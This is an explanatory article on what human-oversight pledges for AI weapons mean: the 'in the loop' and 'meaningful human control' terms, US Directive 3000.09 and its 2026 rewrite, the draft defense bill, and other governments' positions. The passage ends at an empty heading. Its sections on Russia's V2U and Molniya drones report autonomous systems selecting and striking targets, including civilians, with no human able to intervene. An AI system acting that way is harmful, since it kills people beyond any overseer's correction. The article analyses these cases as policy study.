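# Human-oversight pledges for AI in weapons and surveillance

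## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean?

Human oversight of AI in weapons and surveillance means that people direct, approve or supervise what the AI does. Governments and AI companies have promised such oversight many times, in speeches, military directives, usage policies and contracts. They mostly use the same few phrases, and seldom say what they require: a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", "appropriate" judgment, and "meaningful" control. For example, "in the loop" describes both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" on whatever the screen shows next.

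Most of this vocabulary grew up around weapons, and it is hard to follow without some idea of how an attack proceeds.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from first sighting to explosion the "kill chain". Armies divide it in different ways, but six steps will do.

| Step | The work | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Cameras, radar or intercepted signals pick something up | Watch the feed, or choose the area and leave the watching to software |
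| Identify | Someone or something settles whether it is a tank or a tractor | Study the image and other intelligence, or accept a label |
| Select | One object among many becomes the target | Choose it freely, or choose from a ranked list |
| Approve | A commander weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians | Decide on this target, or approve a whole class of targets in advance |
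| Strike | The weapon flies to the target and explodes | Steer to the end, keep a hand on the abort switch, or let go |
| Assess | Someone checks what the weapon hit | Review the footage, order a second attack or call a halt |

In practice, people and machines share the steps. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes one Russian arrangement that uses drones made by ZALA Aero. A reconnaissance drone spots possible targets and sends video to a ground station. Operators there choose the target and send its coordinates and picture to a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive into it. One operator of the company's Lancet munition said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature for the final approach that "takes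 over and does the job".

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that operating one small strike drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to monitor the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. Armies want to use software to reduce that number, and each reduction removes a person from one of the six steps.

### In, on and out of the loop

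The "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again, so the result of each action guides the next. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the idea from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics in the mid-20th century to airliner autopilots, which changed the pilot's job from steering the aircraft to setting limits and watching. For any such system, an engineer can ask whether a person is part of the loop or outside it.

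The best-known version for weapons comes from "Losing Humanity", a report that Human Rights Watch (2012) released with a call for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot act on a target until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets, and nobody can step in once it is active.

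If the supervisor is too slow or distracted to act, or is dead, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, while a weapon with a human on the loop attacks. Human Rights Watch recognized this weakness of the on-the-loop arrangement from the start. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised so little that the human was in effect out of the loop.

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) classifies the weapons themselves in its policy Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can intervene. Just Security's *The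 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised, which leaves "out of the loop" for unsupervised autonomous weapons.

"Semi-autonomous" matches "in the loop" only roughly, partly because of the phrase "target groups". Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks sighted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. Just Security points out that it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the weapon could still count as semi-autonomous even though no person approved any of the tanks it hits. A strict reading of "in the loop" would rule that out.

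The match also fails because the same machine can belong to more than one class. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can complete a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to engage each target, which puts a human in the loop. The class depends on an order or a software setting, which an outsider inspecting the drone would not find. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. But after its use in Libya, which a UN report described in 2021, some analysts concluded that it had attacked without any data link to an operator. The maker disputes that it was autonomous.

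Autonomy in the Pentagon's sense also does not require modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

### Meaningful human control

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe whether a person is present, but not what that person knows or how long they have to think. Article 36, a small British campaign group that works on the law of weapons, made this criticism in April 2013.

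Its target was a British pledge. A defense minister, Lord Astor, had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the strength of its own sensors, and had considered this "entirely legal" if the software assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* set the two side by side and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group named three minimum requirements:

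- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system suggested this object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there, at once and later.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as the list. Article 36 observed that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, in the House of Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister offered the same fact as reassurance, saying of defensive systems with an automatic mode that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said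 more bluntly that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer signals them to.

The phrase spread quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killing, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. That November, 117 states agreed to hold a first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Liu and Xu write that meaningful human control was by then a central theme of the UN talks.

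In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 defined meaningful human control more fully by breaking it into elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting; timely human judgment and action, with a chance to intervene in time; and accountability to a certain standard. Some of these depend on engineers' work years before a war. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four similar features that recur in later definitions: trained operators with clear information, a working means of intervention, a thoroughly tested system and accountability from design to disposal. It adds that a power to intervene means little unless the operator has time to take in the information and decide.

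In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for what a machine does. They drew on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu summarize it, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons, above all to strong reasons against acting. Applied to machines, the theory gives two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own responsibility for the outcome.

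A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, and the reasons against killing the child have no effect on it. The tracing condition fails when the only person named as responsible for an attack never understood the system. Neither condition requires a human to pull the trigger. An automatic gun on a warship that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea might meet both, while a drone whose operator fires on instruction from a screen might meet neither. That result is attractive, but the conditions are awkward to use as a rule because an inspector can't tell by looking at a weapon whether it responds to the right reasons.

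### Control, judgment, involvement, oversight, command

Diplomats argue over the noun in "meaningful human control" as much as the adjective, and with good reason. *Control* is the power to change what happens while it can still be changed, whereas *judgment* is a decision, which a person can make early. A commander who decides in the morning to release a weapon over a valley has used judgment, even if nobody can call the weapon back by noon. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require constant control.

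*Involvement* is a weaker requirement. The British policy of 2022, which campaigners criticized in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, rejects systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". By the minister's 2013 reasoning, a person who sets the parameters is involved. *Oversight* means that somebody watches, but whether that person can stop anything depends on the rest of the sentence in which the word appears. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

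Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". In Australian military doctrine, a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under what Western armies call mission command, an officer sets the purpose and the limits and trusts the soldiers with the rest, without controlling each rifle. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous machines in a similar way. Enemies jam radio links, so a weapon that needs constant approval may be useless in combat, and waiting for approval loses the speed that armies buy such weapons for.

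Their own comparison of the principles of mission command with what machines can do exposes a weakness in their argument. They mark mutual trust as inapplicable, and shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative as applicable only in part. A sergeant who is ordered to attack a headquarters and finds a school there can work out that the officer would not want the attack. Command without control is safe to the extent that a drone can make the same inference.

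### Ten drones and one supervisor

A hypothetical case shows how much these terms differ. Ten armed drones search a town for enemy vehicles, and each sends one possible target a minute to the same supervisor. She has six seconds per target and reviews 600 an hour if she never looks away. If the software is right 95% of the time, 30 of those 600 are mistakes, and it is her job to find them. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, because she has to review the wider situation, look for nearby civilians and call the closest friendly unit. She could then check only 30 targets an hour, so checking all 600 would take twenty supervisors.

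| Formula | What it asks for here | Does the arrangement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | She approves each strike first | Yes, with 600 clicks an hour |
| Human on the loop | She can stop each strike | On paper; if she turns away for half a minute, five go ahead |
| Involvement | A person plays some part, such as choosing the town | Yes, before take-off |
| Oversight | Someone watches | Yes |
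| Appropriate judgment | Someone with authority judges this use acceptable in this setting | Arguable, perhaps before anyone has seen a target |
| Article 36's control | Information, a positive action and accountability for each attack | Action, yes; accountability, on paper; information, no |
| Tracking and tracing | The drones respond to the right reasons, and someone understands them and answers for the result | The software decides the first part; she cannot supply the second at this pace |
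| Human command | The drones stay within a commander's purpose and limits | Perhaps; her six seconds hardly matter |

The "in the loop" row should worry anyone who relies on that phrase. The arrangement qualifies because a human approves every strike, even though nobody has given her the means to recognize a mistaken one. If a strike kills a family, her name will be in the log as the person who approved it.

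Holding the targets in a queue until she has checked them would be a real fix. The drones would then act on only 30 of the 600 reports each hour, and a commander under fire would soon ask why the other 570 were waiting.

### When the machine only recommends

The example would work the same way if the drones were unarmed and only observed, with an artillery crew firing after each click. The software would then be a *decision-support system*, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. Such a system meets the "in the loop" test by design, and it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because it doesn't engage targets itself.

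But the software has already made most of the decisions by finding, labeling and ranking the vehicles. The supervisor can only approve or reject those on its shortlist, and she doesn't see the vehicles it left out or information it had no sensor to collect. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should stop them, which psychologists call automation bias.

Hepworth and colleagues reasonably reply that every piece of information influences a commander, and that a system that merely displays the battlefield decides nothing. This is true of a map, but much less convincing for a ranked list reviewed at six seconds an entry. Bondar and Mande, by contrast, argue that the lethal decision is now made in the software that directs the drones, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software too. But their wording still covers only systems that can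 select *and engage* targets without further human intervention, which would exclude software that always waits for a click, however little the click meant.

### A weapon with nobody to ask

Russia's V2U drone is the standard example of a weapon that reportedly selects and attacks targets unaided. The report comes from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR), which published its findings on June 9, 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's central claim, that the drone has the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". HUR serves one side in the war, though it could show recovered components.

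Russia's first known use of the V2U drone in combat was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that an operator could also fly it by hand over the mobile phone network. According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems for this, while those from October and November had no outside communication at all. This is strong evidence that nobody could approve or veto an attack by the later version, but weaker evidence that the drone chose its own targets, since a drone without a modem might fly to fixed coordinates. As evidence that it did choose them, analysts point to the drones' behavior and to the onboard computer, which reportedly runs an image-recognition network trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people.

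In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military, reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS interprets this as autonomous target selection by a group. Long War Journal says that if the account is right, the AI may have failed to tell civilians from soldiers, or its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets. Drones that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still carried modems, which is another reason for caution about whether the V2Us acted autonomously. One CSIS paper says that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, while another says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest.

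A strike a year later left better evidence. On July 6, 2026, a drone of another type, a Molniya, exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for an operator, no radio signals from the group of about six drones, and an unencrypted minicomputer with terrain images and target-recognition code, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. In the reconstruction in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that particular gas station, and on the last stretch it chose its own target, probably a propane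 tank, but failed to get around a building and blew up nearby.

So a person chose the gas station, and the drone then selected which tank to hit. By the British minister's reasoning about automatic defenses, a human was involved because someone had set the parameters. A lawyer using the Pentagon's definitions could try to argue that the tanks at one gas station were a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. By Article 36's test, the attack was not under meaningful human control because nobody could see what the drone was about to hit.

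## What does United States policy require of the humans who use autonomous weapons?

An American drone that picked out its own target, as the Molniya did at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, would not break Pentagon policy for that reason alone. The Pentagon first issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The United States prohibits neither the development nor the use of fully autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in its *Defense Primer* for members of Congress, though news reports have often wrongly described the directive as a ban. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

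### What the directive asks of people

The central rule requires the Pentagon to have autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "designed to allow commanders and operators" to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The verb "allow" makes this a rule about design. A weapon complies if it lets people use their judgment, whether or not they do. The judgment also concerns "the use of force", which can mean a whole mission rather than each target. The Congressional Research Service also reads the sentence as calling for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control. The directive's glossary does not define what level of judgment would be "appropriate".

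Other clauses do address people directly. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire). The military services must certify that operators have trained for the weapon. Senior commanders must use it in line with its design, testing and approval.

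Most of the remaining rules concern the machine. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see what state it is in and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human in the loop, but a weapon can comply by breaking off without any human input.

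The directive can't require a human to be "in the loop", because it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human action. It also never uses the phrase. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe what American forces do in practice.

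### Tests, reviews and exemptions

Before troops get an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later software changes call for new tests to make sure an update has not weakened a safety feature.

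Under the Pentagon directive's definition of failure, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating them. Much therefore depends on the testers, especially the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets the standards for realistic trials and decides which changes require a new trial. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

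Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
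| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Risk of mistakes | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to people and things that are not targets | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can correct it quickly |
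| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Four kinds of weapon skip these senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that they fire only at equipment (an incoming missile, say) and not at people;
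- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

The rule on human judgment, the tests and the legal review still apply to all four. A drone that can work in either mode needs the senior reviews even if its crews mostly use the semi-autonomous one. This partly solves the problem that an outsider can't see which mode a drone is in. However, the service that wants the weapon initially decides whether it is exempt. The service has to document its reasons, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises only if asked.

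The directive's exclusions include cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion has become more important. The directive covers a weapon whose own software finds and ranks targets for its operator, but it appears not to cover a separate program at headquarters that does the same ranking.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who carry out the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the weapon must still be tested and attacks with it must still be lawful. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of every waiver, and to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

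### A drone that could pass

To see what United States policy permits, suppose the Army wants a drone without a radio because the enemy jams every frequency. The drone would search a square of desert, ten kilometers on a side, for half an hour and attack any armored vehicle it recognized.

Under the directive, a general class such as "armored vehicles" is not a specific target group, so this drone is autonomous. Nobody supervises it and it kills people, so no exemption applies and it has to pass both reviews. The officials will ask whether it stays within its square and its half-hour limit, how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and whether its crews know its weaknesses. If the answers satisfy them, a commander who believes that only enemy armor is in the square may launch it. After launch, nobody will see what it attacks or be able to call it back, even if a friendly column enters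 the square by mistake.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might still prohibit a drone without a radio. It requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, which include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". No person can do that to a drone without a radio. But the principle does not specify that a person must do it, and a lawyer could argue that a timer or an onboard check is enough.

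If the senior officials accept that argument, the attack requires no human judgment beyond the commander's choice of place, time and weapon before launch.

### The argument over "appropriate"

The Pentagon's defense of its flexible standard starts from real differences between weapons. A ship's crew facing thirty missiles has seconds to respond, and the ship could sink if someone had to approve each interception. The missiles carry no people, whereas a drone that hunts for vehicles near a village could kill civilians. Jamming can also cut the radio link that an operator would need to approve an attack. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. According to another American paper from that year, automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately,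 with less risk to civilians.

Critics object that a word as flexible as "appropriate" can excuse anything. According to the 2018 paper, what is appropriate can differ by weapon, domain, type of warfare, operational context and even between functions of one weapon. Some combination of these could probably justify almost any arrangement. For example, the six-second reviews in the ten-drone example might be inappropriate over a town at peace but appropriate if the same town were under attack.

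"Reasonable care" is a vague legal standard that works well because courts have applied it in thousands of published cases, so a driver or a surgeon has a fair idea of what it requires. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no comparable body of decisions to clarify it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed very little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. No weapon is publicly known to have failed review because it left people too little judgment.

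The example of missile defense justifies different rules for different weapons, but it doesn't justify having no minimum requirement for any of them. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons is already quite precise. It covers weapons that target equipment, with an operator who can step in, when an attack is too fast or too large for slower methods. The directive could have specified just as precisely what a commander must know before releasing a drone that hunts for people.

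Still, a weapon that leaves its intended area, or that nobody tested against jamming, violates the directive however "appropriate" is interpreted. The directive is strict about whether a machine does what its commander intended, but much less strict about how much the commander must know.

### The rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to complete the update and called for annual reviews after that.

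The order contains few instructions about the update's content. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Another clause covers ending contracts with companies that resist the policy.

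The memorandum never mentions "human judgment". "Human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. The closest term to an oversight requirement is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet that definition if an officer reviewed its strikes the next day and then had the software adjusted. A classified annex, due at the same time as the rewrite, may contain more on oversight.

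Early readers disagreed about where this would lead. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) guessed that the Pentagon might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", although the 2023 directive contains no such requirements. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz, who has left government, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. That is a fair point about malfunctions, but even a perfectly reliable weapon can leave its operator with nothing to decide.

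A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by June 26. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that follow a recommendation from decision-support software, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's citizens so that the ally closes its bases to the United States. Other questions were whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon office, has any staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

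The letter is shrewdly framed, since a defense secretary who wants speed may still listen to an argument about dead American soldiers and lost bases. Gallego voiced concern that a revision might curtail human judgment, but none of the letter's six questions is about how much human judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the date, or he may have signed a version that the Pentagon has not released. The congressional defense committees should know which, because a law passed for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. If the rewrite was finished on time, they would have been notified by early October. Until a new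 text is released, the public cannot tell whether the sentence about human judgment is still in the directive.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The military has meanwhile revised its targeting doctrine, which guides commanders on how to choose and strike targets with any weapon and so applies to many decisions that the directive doesn't cover. Bloomberg reported on the revision in June 2026, based on internal documents it had seen. Two Russian outlets summarized the report: Life.ru in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) and the state-owned Sputnik, in Chinese, in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026).

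According to Sputnik, the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under present rules, but it foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The speed of future wars and the progress of rivals might even require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed years of study. Life.ru presented the possibility as a plan, with a headline saying that the Pentagon will entrust AI with the choice of targets. These are second-hand accounts from outlets with an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, and the key phrases are translated.

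The Pentagon told NOTUS that it ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The reported wording agrees with this assurance for the present, if "initiate" means that a person starts each attack, but differs about the future. AI that initiates an attack "under human control" could leave the human in the loop or only on the loop. The official's "always" would rule out leaving the human only on the loop, at least for decisions that the Pentagon considers critical.

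### The defense bill

Because the directive is only a policy, an administration can rewrite it in 90 days. A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft still largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

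The draft takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, but it would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, while the directive only asks for weapons that allow it. The draft also calls for designs and practices that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace that phrase to Kelly.

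The draft then requires that human operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These demands go well beyond the 2023 directive, and the radio-less drone over the desert would struggle to meet the first of them. The records could help investigators find out whether the person who approved a strike had any real basis for doing so. But NOTUS points out that the draft, like the directive, never specifies what the human judgment should look like. A supervisor with only six seconds to use a working abort switch might therefore still comply.

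The provision on nuclear weapons is the firmest. It would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", without qualifying the ban with the word "appropriate". It would not forbid using AI to help choose the missiles' targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The draft would bar the military from using AI to track what NOTUS calls "constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the U.S." The Arms Control Association considers this provision less specific than the protections in other Democratic bills.

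The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses, with reports to Congress. Aviation regulators have long learned from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. A similar record for weapons could supply some of the missing cases that would show what "appropriate" means in practice, at least to people with clearance to read it.

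By December the bill was close to its final form but not yet law. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee had included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and the House passed its own version of the bill on July 22. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final act. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both chambers' versions. The House published a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not settled everything. The committee's brief announcement does not mention the AI rules, so the June provisions are best treated as a proposal that the final act may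 weaken or drop.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons without waiting for the law. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. This one would bring the services' scattered drone programs together under a four-star officer.

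Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin work by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones.

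A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the defense bill lists permission for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", which suggests that the senators and Hegseth want much the same thing. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

Under the 2023 directive, the new commander would have to keep each weapon within the uses the senior officials approved, and go back to them before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. The commander would also be under orders to field drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.

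## What have other governments promised, and why have they not agreed on a definition?

American policy binds only Americans, but nearly every other government with an advanced military also endorses some kind of human control over weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have spent twelve years trying to turn those endorsements into a single text, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years.

### What each wording would forbid

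Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising a system live or setting its limits in advance. The policy would therefore forbid a weapon released with no limits on where, when or what it attacks, but probably no army wants such a weapon.

Israeli diplomats have said at the UN talks that human judgment will always be part of the process, and that people apply it over a weapon's whole life cycle. That includes design and testing, so an engineer's judgment in a laboratory could count. Under that reading, the pledge rules out no weapon, because people design all of them. It is also consistent with the use of software to recommend targets in Gaza, where the Israeli army says an officer approves each one.

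Russia's papers for the talks define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Russia's own V2U drone, which dives into its target, is arguably ordnance, so the definition may not cover it. Russia proposes no new prohibition, because it considers the existing laws of war sufficient.

China supports a ban, but on a very small class of weapons. A Chinese position paper of 2018 gave five features of the weapons it had in mind, and a 2022 paper kept much the same list for those it calls "unacceptable":

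- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China appears to require all five. A weapon that met them all would threaten the army that launched it as much as the enemy, so a country would lose nothing by giving it up. Neither the V2U nor the Molniya that struck the gas station would meet all five, since each reportedly carried software to recognize particular targets and nobody has reported that either one learns in flight. The 2022 paper also has a category of "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

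The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended much more specific rules in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. The ICRC would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, and require human supervisors who can step in and switch them off.

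Most of the states that want a treaty favor a similar two-tier structure that would ban weapons people cannot meaningfully control and regulate the rest. How much the ban would cover depends on the definition of control.

The American example of a drone without a radio is a useful test because a commander sets the drone's limits before launch, but nobody can supervise or recall it afterwards.

| Whose wording | Could an army use the desert drone? |
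|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Probably, because a commander set its limits |
| Israel | Yes, because people applied judgment when they designed, tested and launched it |
| Russia | Yes, if existing law permits the attack |
| China | Unclear: nobody can suspend it, as an "acceptable" weapon requires, but it lacks several features of an "unacceptable" one |
| Red Cross | No, because nobody can supervise it or step in |
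| States that want a treaty | No, if they adopt Article 36's test, since nobody has information about the individual attack |

All four governments in the table have industries that build military drones, and none of their formulas clearly rules this one out.

### Russia's objection

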